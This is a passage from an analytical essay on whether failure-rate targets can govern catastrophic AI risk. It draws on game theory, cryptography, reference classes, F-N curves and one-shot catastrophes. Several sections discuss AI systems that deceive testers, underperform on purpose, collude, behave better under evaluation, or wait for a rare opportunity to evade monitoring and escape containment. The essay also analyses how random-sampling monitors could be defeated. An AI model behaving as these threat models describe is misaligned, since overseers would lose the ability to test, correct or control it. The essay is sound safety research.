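$$0.625 \times 6 + 0.375 \times 10 = 7.5,$$

or $7.5 million, which is worse than leaving the guard at the first site permanently. Randomness protects the defender only while the outcome of the draw is secret.

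The list of sites also has to be complete. If the defender has forgotten a third, unguarded site where an attack would cost $20 million, the cap does not hold. The cap limits only the average loss. An attack on the first site still has a 37.5% chance of succeeding and costing the full $10 million, which may be unacceptable if the defender could not recover from it.

Simulating the attacker can bring the expected loss below the cap if the simulation is right. Suppose it gives a 70% chance of an attack on the first site. Guarding that site all the time has an expected loss of $1.8 million, less than half the cap. If the simulation is wrong and the attacker adapts, the loss is $6 million. A defender with good intelligence about a careless opponent might reasonably take that risk, but the risk is harder to justify against an opponent nobody understands.

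### Security definitions in cryptography

Cryptographers go further than the two-site game, because they do not list the attacks at all. In a common type of definition, an encryption scheme is secure if

$$P(A \text{ breaks the scheme}) \le \varepsilon$$

for every attacker $A$ that uses at most $t$ steps of computation. Where an attacker could succeed half the time by tossing a coin, for example when trying to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, the definition limits the improvement on one half instead. More theoretical versions let the attacker's budget grow as any fixed power of the key length, and require the probability of success to shrink faster than one over any such power.

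"Every attacker" includes attackers who use methods that nobody has invented yet. The definition uses no distribution over attackers, so it doesn't depend on estimating how common each kind is. The probability comes from the defender's random choice of a secret key and any random choices the attacker makes.

For example, a 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values. An attacker who can only guess keys, and can try $2^{80}$ of them, succeeds with probability $2^{80}/2^{128}$, or about 1 in 280 trillion. Failure is still possible, since the attacker might guess the key on the first attempt. The probability is a worst case over attackers and an average over keys. Banks and governments rely on schemes designed to meet security definitions of this kind.

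The same idea would remove the advantage of the attacker who knew which one of the million inputs fails. If the system's designers could choose the failing input at random for each deployment and keep it secret, even the best attacker would have to search for it. Sending $n$ different requests would find it with probability $n$ in a million, so 1,000 requests would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Contrary to the reply, a probability can therefore still describe the risk when there is an adversary.

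AI developers may not be able to make such a claim. A language model's failures come from its training rather than from a secret random choice, and every copy of the model has the same ones, so attackers can study them. Cryptographic proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve with the attacker's computing power. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to solve the best-known of these problems, which gives some reason to trust the assumption, but it is unclear what could give similar confidence about a model's behaviour. The proofs also cover only the attacks that the definition of security allows, so they offer no protection against a thief who copies the key from a laptop. These are serious obstacles to proving such a claim about AI, but they are not objections to combining probability with a worst case.

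### When the AI is the adversary

In all these examples, a person attacks the system. Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have a different case in mind, in which the AI system itself works against the people testing it.

Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system encounters a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. Its behavior may be erratic or serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but uses its abilities for a goal its developers did not intend.

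The distinction matters for failure rates because a malign system can choose when to misbehave. Suppose an AI takes a million actions a year, ten of which could cause a catastrophe if it misbehaved, and it misbehaves once a year. A benign failure that is unrelated to the stakes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling on one of those ten actions, while a malign failure may fall on one of them almost every time. Both failure rates are one in a million actions, but the expected harm could differ by a factor of 100,000.

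Christiano thinks developers might be able to eliminate malign failures even in the worst case, but that doing so for benign failures is neither possible nor necessary. He argues that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training develops intelligence only in parts of a model that do something on the training data. Whatever would drive the failure should therefore be active during training, even if it has no bad effects there, and inspectors who could understand the model's internal workings might find it. The argument is informal and depends on tools for inspecting models becoming much better than those available when he made it. If it is right, though, testers do not need to recreate the dangerous situation to detect the danger.

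The Alignment Research Center explains why recreating the situation may be impossible. A deceptive system might know that it will one day receive a particular input that gives it a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers do not know about that input, or cannot produce it, they cannot learn from testing what the system would do when it receives it.

Brown and Cox's point about terrorists applies here too, since the adversary has information that the analysts lack. The problem is worse here in one respect, because intelligence agencies can at least study past terrorist attacks, while a system waiting for its first opportunity to cause harm has left no such record.

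*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a related criticism of AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published the paper, which gives its writers' own views and not necessarily the institute's. The paper reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and compares them with risk management in mature fields such as nuclear power and petroleum. Those fields have stricter standards, even though their worst accidents are far less severe than extinction and "the system being assessed cannot actively subvert the assessment itself".

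An AI system, unlike a reactor, may behave better when it is being tested, so its test results may not show how it will behave in use. Collman and colleagues stress that capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, because a capable model may be able to underperform on purpose. They found that the frameworks did not adequately allow for tests that miss a danger. They also warn that against a system optimised to exploit gaps, covering 99% of the possible threats could mean a successful defence only 1% of the time. Such a system resembles an attacker who knows which input will fail, rather than a user who chooses inputs at random.

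Their contrast with mature fields is a little too sharp. Car regulators discovered in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. But people had designed that software for a known test, and anyone could measure the cars' emissions on the road. Testers cannot rely on either advantage with an AI system that waits for a rare opportunity.

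Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, the chance that tests miss a dangerous capability, the reliability of safeguards and the risk that remains. They say sound engineering requires a number even when it is a guess. Anthropic's verbal ratings do not meet that demand. So some of the people most worried about an AI that could defeat its own assessment are asking its developers for more statements of probability.

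### Replies to the hidden opportunity

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect a deceptive system by estimating how often it would mistake a test for a real opportunity. This fails if the system can recognise a real opportunity with certainty. It also requires a detector that can tell when an action is catastrophic. ARC suggests using a weaker, trusted AI for this and giving it more time to examine each action than the stronger system took to propose it. If the weaker AI cannot recognise some catastrophic actions and the stronger system can tell which, the estimated alarm rate could be close to zero even for a very dangerous system.

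ARC's more ambitious reply is that the estimate should draw on everything the AI knows. Training gave the AI whatever knowledge it uses to recognise its opportunity, so a second process, run alongside training with a similar amount of compute, might be able to build an estimator with the same knowledge. The estimator would assign the hidden input the same probability as the AI does, and the analysts would no longer know less than their adversary. ARC describes this as a hope, but it would address the problem directly if it worked.

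A third possibility is to limit what the AI could achieve whatever it does, as cryptographers do with attackers, instead of predicting its behaviour. Suppose a company secretly selects 5% of an AI's actions at random and examines them before they take effect. If the AI needs to get 100 harmful actions past the company, the chance that none of them is selected is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, whatever strategy it follows. As in the two-site game, this assumes that the AI can't predict which actions will be selected and that the examiners recognise a harmful action when they see one. The limit is nearly useless if one action is enough, because that action has a 95% chance of escaping examination. The company would then have to examine every action that could do irreversible harm, which requires knowing which actions those are.

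The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose has a similar aim, but it requires its candidate theories to include the true theory of how the world works. That is a strong assumption when the danger comes from something the AI understands and its overseers do not.

### Definition, decisions and estimation

Of the three tests for a difference in kind, the question of definition supports the reply least. Anyone willing to state their beliefs can use adversarial risk analysis to get a distribution over the opponent's choices. Anyone unwilling can use a minimax cap or a cryptographic bound, which hold for every choice the opponent could make. The same applies when the AI is the opponent. Even the hidden opportunity has a probability if probabilities are treated as degrees of belief, but the testers' probability for it may be badly wrong.

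The reply does much better on decisions. A failure rate averaged over past use can be accurate and still lead to the wrong defence, as it did when the analyst guarded the first site and when a defender trusted the totals for attacks A and B. Measuring the old rate more precisely would not have improved either decision, so the failure is one of kind rather than degree. It counts against average-case claims in particular, though strategic classification shows that worst-group claims are vulnerable too. But the better decision in each example was also based on an expected loss, so the reply has not shown that decisions about adversaries need a no-failure claim.

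Whether adaptive adversaries make failure rates harder to estimate in degree or in kind depends on who the adversary is. Against outside attackers, a developer can hire testers with similar skills, pay for more searching and fix what they find. The attackers may still find flaws first, but more effort helps, so the difference is one of degree. When an AI system can recognise an opportunity its testers cannot reproduce, more tests from the same distribution add nothing, which meets the criterion for a difference in kind. That would change if inspecting the model's internal workings, or using an estimator as well informed as the model, could find the danger without reproducing the opportunity. Neither method can yet do this for the most capable models.

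## Catastrophes that cannot be repeated

The reply's remaining premise is that a failure rate requires repeated trials, which are impossible for a catastrophe that can happen only once. But people regularly give probabilities to single events, such as an election result or a particular asteroid hitting the Earth. Whether such a probability can support a reliability target depends on what it means and how anyone could check it.

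### What a single probability means

On the frequency view, a probability is a long-run share of cases, so a single event has no probability of its own. The propensity view treats a probability as a physical tendency. A fair coin tends to land heads half the time, and it has that tendency even if someone tosses it once and then melts it down. On the degree-of-belief view, a probability is how confident someone is, which can be measured, for example, by the odds at which they would bet.

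Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a problem usually raised against frequency views also affects the propensity and belief views, even though these seem to allow probabilities for unrepeatable events. Every case belongs to many reference classes, which can give different probabilities, and often nothing determines which class is right. Someone who claims that a reactor has a tendency to melt down must say whether to hold fixed the design, the particular plant, or that plant with tonight's crew. The belief view can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is as acceptable as an even chance, and neither gives anyone a reason to act. If evidence has to constrain beliefs, the problem returns, because someone must choose which past cases count as evidence. Hájek concludes that conditional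 probabilities are the basic kind, so a probability of catastrophe always depends on some description of the case.

*The propensity theory* (2007), from the same journal issue, disputes that the problem is so general and offers a solution for propensities based on a theory of causes. That solution should help most where people already understand the causes at work, which they do not for a new AI system.

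Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle from legal philosophy. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if one goes by the whole crowd, 10% if one goes by the scouts and 33% if one goes by the Canadians. (The counts happen to settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so somebody belongs to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. With 20 payers in the crowd, the puzzle would stand.)

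A forecaster assessing a new AI model faces the same choice. If $n$ earlier products have no known failures, the rule gives the next one a failure probability of $1/(n+2)$. Suppose the forecaster considers three classes.

| Reference class | Catastrophes so far | Estimate for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| All language models released | 0 in 200 | 0.5% |
| Models from this company using this training method | 0 in 8 | 10% |
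| Models able to defeat their developer's safeguards | 0 in 0 | 50% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100, even though the forecaster has the same evidence each time. The most relevant reference class is the only one that contains no cases.

### What "per deployment" counts

A limit of one catastrophe per million deployments has the same form as aviation's limit per flight-hour, but "deployment" can mean either a running copy of a model or the release of a new model. If it means a running copy, a company can soon reach a million. All the copies have the same weights, however, so if the danger is a flaw in the weights, a million copies amount to one case. If it means a release, the cases are distinct but few, and each model differs from the last in the ways that matter most.

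Aircraft differ too, but the FAA's average covers aircraft of one certified type. Anthropic (2025) attempted something similar in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 by stating the conditions under which the argument would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, released later that year, did not. Because the reference class stopped covering new models within months, it can hardly supply a rate per release.

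This problem also affects fairness research, because nobody can observe the probability that a particular defendant will reoffend. Roth and Tolbert show why it is less serious there. Suppose two models predict which of 10,000 patients will return to hospital within 12 weeks. They agree about most patients, but for 1,000 of them one model gives a 10% chance and the other gives 30%. After 12 weeks, the hospital can count how many of those 1,000 returned. If 300 did, the first model was wrong, and if 200 did, both were wrong by ten percentage points. Whatever the count, at least one model was off by ten points or more for that group, and its makers can use the result to correct it. The method builds on multicalibration, which fairness researchers developed to make predictions accurate on average within many overlapping groups.

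Counting outcomes cannot settle which forecast was right for a single patient. The patient returns or does not, and either forecast could have been reasonable. A forecast of a single catastrophe has the same problem, and there may also be nobody left to check it. The two fields therefore differ in scale. Neither can verify its claims about individual cases one by one, but fairness auditors can verify theirs in aggregate across thousands of cases.

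### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose somebody does calculate a very small probability for an unrepeatable catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let $s$ be the probability that the argument is sound, $q$ the probability of the catastrophe if it is, and $r$ the probability of the catastrophe if it is not. The overall probability is then a weighted average of the two:

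$$s\,q + (1-s)\,r.$$

In their example, a report puts the catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. The reader also thinks the catastrophe unlikely even then, at another 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's experts refined their estimate to one in a trillion, the reader's figure would still be one in a million. If they had reported 1 in 1,000, the correction would have made no noticeable difference. The formula is the one that justified a higher risk rating for a company less sure of its own safety argument, but here it also shows that below a certain level a smaller stated probability conveys nothing.

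A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and retraction catches only conspicuous errors. High stakes and good physics do not prevent mistakes either. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one isotope of lithium.

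Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance that an American collider would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. An error was found after the collider had run for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers on any planet would find that their planet had survived, even if most planets had not. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that expert arguments contain unnoticed flaws, but not that a flaw usually means danger.

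The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed matters as much as the chance of a flaw. When the Large Hadron Collider was about to start, Ord and colleagues considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They said that few people had any idea what the chance of disaster given a flaw actually was. An advocate of the collider could reply that most flawed safety arguments are about things that are safe anyway, such as dropping a pencil. For AI, however, many researchers think that a seriously flawed safety argument would leave a substantial chance of harm.

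Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate of 40% as easily as raise it. But when an argument yields a probability of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt about the argument tends to raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce this doubt, even if no argument can remove it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, and a third argument resting on the same assumption would barely help.

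Aviation calculations can also be wrong, but failures in flight reveal the error. If a failure condition rated at one in a billion per flight-hour occurred once in a million hours, the example fleet would have about 15 such failures in the 15 million hours it flies each year. By contrast, a mistaken estimate for an unrepeatable catastrophe can go undetected until the catastrophe happens.

### When average performance is enough

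Christiano's low-stakes condition, under which only average behaviour matters, describes the situations in which people can rely on this kind of correction. It has a mathematical form. Let a system make $T$ decisions in sequence, and let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if it produces output $y$ at step $t$ and then behaves as a well-aligned system would at every later step. If $y_t$ is what it produces and $y^*_t$ is what the aligned system would have produced, the goal is

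$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big] \;\le\; c\,\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The left side is the total value lost. On the right, $\rho$ is the most that one decision can change the expected value of the future, $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results of an earlier one, and $c$ is a constant. The losses add up this way because each term counts only the damage done by one decision.

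Suppose $c$ is 1, a decision can cost at most $1, and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Over a million decisions, the bound allows a loss of $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million, it allows $1 million, or one cent per decision. The system may do badly whenever its inputs change, but it loses little during each adjustment, and the average loss shrinks as decisions accumulate. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this type for simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that something similar should hold.

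Now let each decision be worth $v$, so that the whole sequence is worth $vT$, and suppose that one bad decision can destroy everything that follows. Then $\rho$ can be as large as $vT$, and the bound becomes

$$c\,(vT)\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

With $c$ equal to 1, this bound is at least the total value $vT$, and it exceeds $vT$ whenever there is more than one decision. The system could lose everything without violating the bound, so the bound offers no assurance. A longer run weakens it further, whereas in the low-stakes case a longer run lowered the average.

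A wrongful arrest after a false face match is high-stakes for the person arrested. But a police force that discovers a hundred such arrests can raise the match threshold, and courts can order compensation, so the damage done before a correction stays small compared with everything the system affects. The bound depends on the ratio of that damage, $\rho k$, to the total. The ratio rises gradually from a bad film recommendation to a bad medical diagnosis, and average performance becomes a poorer guide as it rises. A low ratio doesn't make a system safe, because, as Christiano notes, things could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

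### Two systems with ten expected deaths

The failure rate is also much more informative about some systems than others. For example, two systems can each cause an expected 10 deaths a year. The first consists of 1,000 independent deployments, each with a 1% chance per year of killing one person. The second also has 1,000 deployments, but they share a flaw that has a 1% chance per year of killing 1,000 people at once.

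| | Independent deployments | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no deaths in a year | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 4 to 16 deaths | 96% | 0% |
| Chance of 1,000 deaths | Effectively zero | 1% |

After one year, the operator of the first system knows roughly how dangerous it is. If the true risk were twice as high, about 20 people would die and somebody would investigate. The second system would most likely have no accidents that year, and doubling its risk would lower the chance of this only from 99% to 98%. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that its annual risk is no higher than 1% would take about 300 years without an accident.

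Real systems probably have both kinds of failure, which makes the record more misleading. Suppose each deployment has a 0.9% chance of an independent failure that kills one person, and there is also a 0.1% chance of a shared failure that kills 1,000. The expected total is again 10 deaths, nine from independent failures and one from the shared failure. In nearly every year, the operator would count about nine deaths. The operator would need roughly 40 years of data to distinguish nine deaths a year from ten, and the lower count would look like an improvement. A company with plenty of data on ordinary failures may therefore know very little about the shared failure that would end its business.

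The strength of the evidence from a safe year also depends on what the 1% describes. If the flaw is certainly present and something triggers it in one year out of a hundred, a safe year is weak evidence of safety. If the flaw has a 1% chance of existing but would certainly be triggered within the year if it existed, a safe year proves that it is absent. Operators usually do not know which case applies.

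### Shared failures among alignment techniques

A developer that relies on several safeguards needs to know whether one condition could defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the earlier figure of one in ten billion, for ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten, partly as a warning. If the ten always fail together, the chance that all of them fail is still one in ten. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how much their failures overlap. A 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would make the combined risk about 100 million times the figure for independent techniques.

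In the paper, Dung and Mai tried to find out how much overlap there is. They asked whether each of seven techniques would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions, such as sudden jumps in capability, deception that emerges early in training, and collusion between AI systems. They relied on argument and a reading of the literature, and judged vulnerability without assigning probabilities.

The three techniques that are cheapest to use share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. In the second, another AI supplies the ratings, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three would be vulnerable if the model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if good behaviour in training fails to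 carry over to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. It might be much less capable than the alternatives, so companies would be tempted not to use it.

Dung and Mai found some useful differences between the techniques. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Editing a model's internal representations is immune to collusion but not to early deception. If the two techniques are compatible, combining them would cover most of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and another researcher could fill in many of the entries differently. It still shows that the techniques' failure probabilities should not be multiplied as though they were independent, but it does not give a figure to use instead.

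### Limits that tighten with the death toll

Regulators of hazardous industries often want large accidents to be disproportionately rare. They can write that into a limit with an F-N curve, where $F(N)$ is the expected number of accidents per year that kill $N$ or more people. A typical limit has the form

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}},$$

where $C$ sets the overall level and $a$ sets how quickly the limit tightens. If $a$ is 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. If $a$ is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. The Netherlands has used $a = 2$ and $C = 1/1{,}000$ as a guide for industrial sites, starting at 10 deaths. That allows one accident with 10 or more deaths in 100,000 years, and one with 1,000 or more in a billion years.

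Of the two systems with 10 expected deaths, the one with the shared flaw exceeds this limit by a factor of ten million. The limit does not apply to the one with independent deployments, because no single accident kills 10 people, so a regulator would have to limit each person's risk instead. Both kinds of limit are statements of probability. A society can therefore care much more about one disaster than about many scattered deaths and still use aggregate claims, as with the separate limit on mass failures in the example of the million requests.

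If the Dutch formula were extended to the death of all eight billion people, it would allow a frequency of about 1.6 in $10^{23}$ per year. No safety argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, because the chance of a flaw in the argument would be many times higher. Hong Kong's guideline for hazardous installations uses $a = 1$, but it almost prohibits any risk of accidents that could kill more than 1,000 people. It treats them as unacceptable at every frequency on its chart, which goes down to one in a billion years.

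### Harm without an upper bound

Expected harm has a related problem if severity has no maximum. Suppose the probability of a disaster that kills at least $N$ people halves each time $N$ doubles. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the expected harm, and the total grows without limit. A company that halved all these probabilities would still face infinite expected harm, so the calculation would not reflect the improvement. An F-N limit with $a = 1$ permits this pattern. With $a = 2$, each tenfold increase in the death toll adds only a tenth as much as the previous one, and the total stays finite.

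Capping the harm of human extinction at the world's population leaves out the loss of all future generations, which Ord and colleagues suggest may be the worst part. A one-in-a-trillion risk of killing eight billion people means 0.008 expected deaths. If extinction also prevented $10^{16}$ future lives, the same risk would mean about 10,000 expected lost lives. The decision would then depend almost entirely on a guess about how many people would live in the distant future.

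*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this difficulty under its usual name, Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes a tiny probability decisive by claiming enormous stakes. It argues that a large possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously, and answers the Pascal's mugging objection by replying that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair answer to someone who wants to ignore the warnings, but it does not help with reliability targets. A target is meant to make the probability tiny, so the objection would apply once a developer met it.

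British safety law suggests a way to act without knowing the total risk. An operator must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting each further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and lowers the annual probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. If the regulator requires companies to spend up to ten times the benefit, the company must install the safeguard. If the catastrophe would cost only $10 billion, the benefit would be $100,000 a year and the company could decline.

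This comparison also fails when harm is unbounded, because every precaution then has an unlimited benefit and the company would have to adopt them all. The rule avoids this problem only where regulators judge practicability by good engineering practice and ignore the size of the disaster. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such practice in aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and surviving a test flight is only one part of the evidence. The paper criticises safety cases for advanced AI that concentrate on whether a finished model shows problems. Engineers can meet a duty to make careful choices at each stage without estimating total harm.

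But such a duty depends on an accepted standard of care, which took other industries decades of accidents to develop. It also gives little guidance on whether to build something at all, because a developer could take every practicable precaution and still face a 5% chance of catastrophe. British nuclear regulation deals with this by adding an upper boundary on each person's probability of death.

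### One-off actions

Anthropic's pilot report shows how the lack of repetition affects the evidence about a real model, Claude Opus 4. The company found that this evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that would require a long, reliable and hidden effort, but "less reassurance" about harm that could result from one-off actions.

This is because the evidence was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes and poor at hiding what it was doing. Suppose a sabotage plan has 20 steps and the model has a 90% chance of completing each one unnoticed. The whole plan would go unnoticed only 12% of the time, so a model that made several attempts would almost certainly be detected. A one-step plan would go unnoticed 90% of the time, and if it succeeded there might be no further attempts to detect. Anthropic also allowed that the model might take clearly misaligned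 actions "in rare isolated contexts", which is where a one-off action would occur.

Much of the reassurance therefore came from the model's weakness, and Anthropic expected near-future models to be able to subvert many of the assessments it had used. It also reported that its staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. The later risk reports used only verbal ratings.

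### The first critical attempt

Some writers believe that aligning very capable AI is unlike ordinary engineering because there is no second chance. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that developers will at some point build a system that could overpower humanity if it tried, and that what they have learned by then must be enough, because nobody would be left to correct a failure.

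Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut the radio link they needed to correct the mistake, nobody could reach the lander to repair it, and they never regained contact. In 1993 NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours had probably leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had experience with earlier probes and knew the relevant chemistry, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

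Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, separates this argument from weaker ones that resemble it. Any failure that must never happen has to be avoided the first time and every time after that. Someone drinking from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, but they need not worry because poison is so unlikely. Irreversibility is alarming only when the probability of failure is substantial. People also sometimes succeed on the first attempt by rehearsing in safer but similar enough conditions, as they did for the Moon landing.

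He adds that developers can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI that tries and fails to seize power. The researcher Sam Marks has argued that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether any theory of rare disasters predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones.

Precursors can be worth a great deal. Suppose a company runs 10,000 trial deployments. In 100 of them the model attempts serious sabotage, and five of those attempts get past the monitoring, but containment stops all five. The company also stages 3,000 escapes to test the containment, and none succeeds, which limits its failure probability to about 1 in 1,000. The estimated chance of a successful escape per deployment is then at most

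$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} \times \frac{5}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}.$$

Without the precursors, 10,000 deployments and no escapes would support a limit of 3 in 10,000, which is 600 times higher. But the calculation with precursors assumes that the staged escapes were as clever as real ones would be. If the next model can defeat the containment half the time, its risk per deployment is 1 in 4,000, and the earlier data would not have shown it.

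The disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky accepts that experience helps, and says that the Mars probes would have failed sooner without it, but he argues that it may not help enough. Commenters on his essay, including some who defend it, describe the dispute as a matter of degree. The space probes show that extensive relevant knowledge can fall short, but they cannot show how far short it will fall for AI, and plenty of other probes have arrived safely.

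Using a precursor also requires understanding it. NASA reduced the shuttle's risk after its accidents because investigators could trace each one to a physical cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can yet analyse an AI's failures in such detail, because developers train these systems and do not design their inner workings. On that view, a near miss might alarm people without showing them what to repair.

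Carlsmith also suggests preventing the critical attempt from arising. If no single AI is ever powerful enough to take over, one system's failure is recoverable. He thinks this is worth working towards, but notes that people may then depend on some AI systems to restrain others. Humanity could still lose control through a common-cause failure, in which many AI systems sought power at about the same time, perhaps because a war gave them all the same opportunity. Failures six months apart would be easier to survive than failures within days of each other, because people could deal with one before the next began. In terms of the low-stakes bound, the aim is to limit both the damage from each decision and the delay before a correction.

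### Whether a single trial changes the kind of claim

The reply is correct if a probability must be the frequency of an event in a long series, because a catastrophe that ends the series has no such frequency. But that definition would also rule out a probability that one particular defendant will reoffend, and fairness researchers use such probabilities routinely. Anyone who accepts them as propensities or degrees of belief can also accept a probability of extinction, and will have the same trouble choosing a reference class in both cases.

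The reply is stronger on estimation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that AI differs only in degree from the Challenger launch, where engineers also had no large statistical trials and had to rely on judgement. But those engineers could examine 24 earlier flights and damaged seals. The difference is one of degree where AI developers have comparably relevant precursors, since more tests and independent arguments can then lower the estimate of the risk. If the dangerous behaviour first appears in a system that can already cause the catastrophe, developers have no smaller failures to count, and the difference is one of kind. Nobody knows how much of the risk falls into each category. Even with such precursors, possible flaws in the analysis make a figure like one in a billion much harder to defend for AI than for an aircraft.

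The reply is most convincing about decisions, but only as an objection to averages. When a single decision can lose everything, a low average failure rate doesn't show that a system is acceptable, however much data supports it, and retraining after the failure comes too late. A limit on the probability of the worst outcome is still relevant to the decision, and a society can use an F-N curve to make that limit as strict as it likes. When harms have no upper bound, expected harm can no longer be used to rank the options, so somebody has to choose a cap, a maximum probability or an outright prohibition on other grounds.
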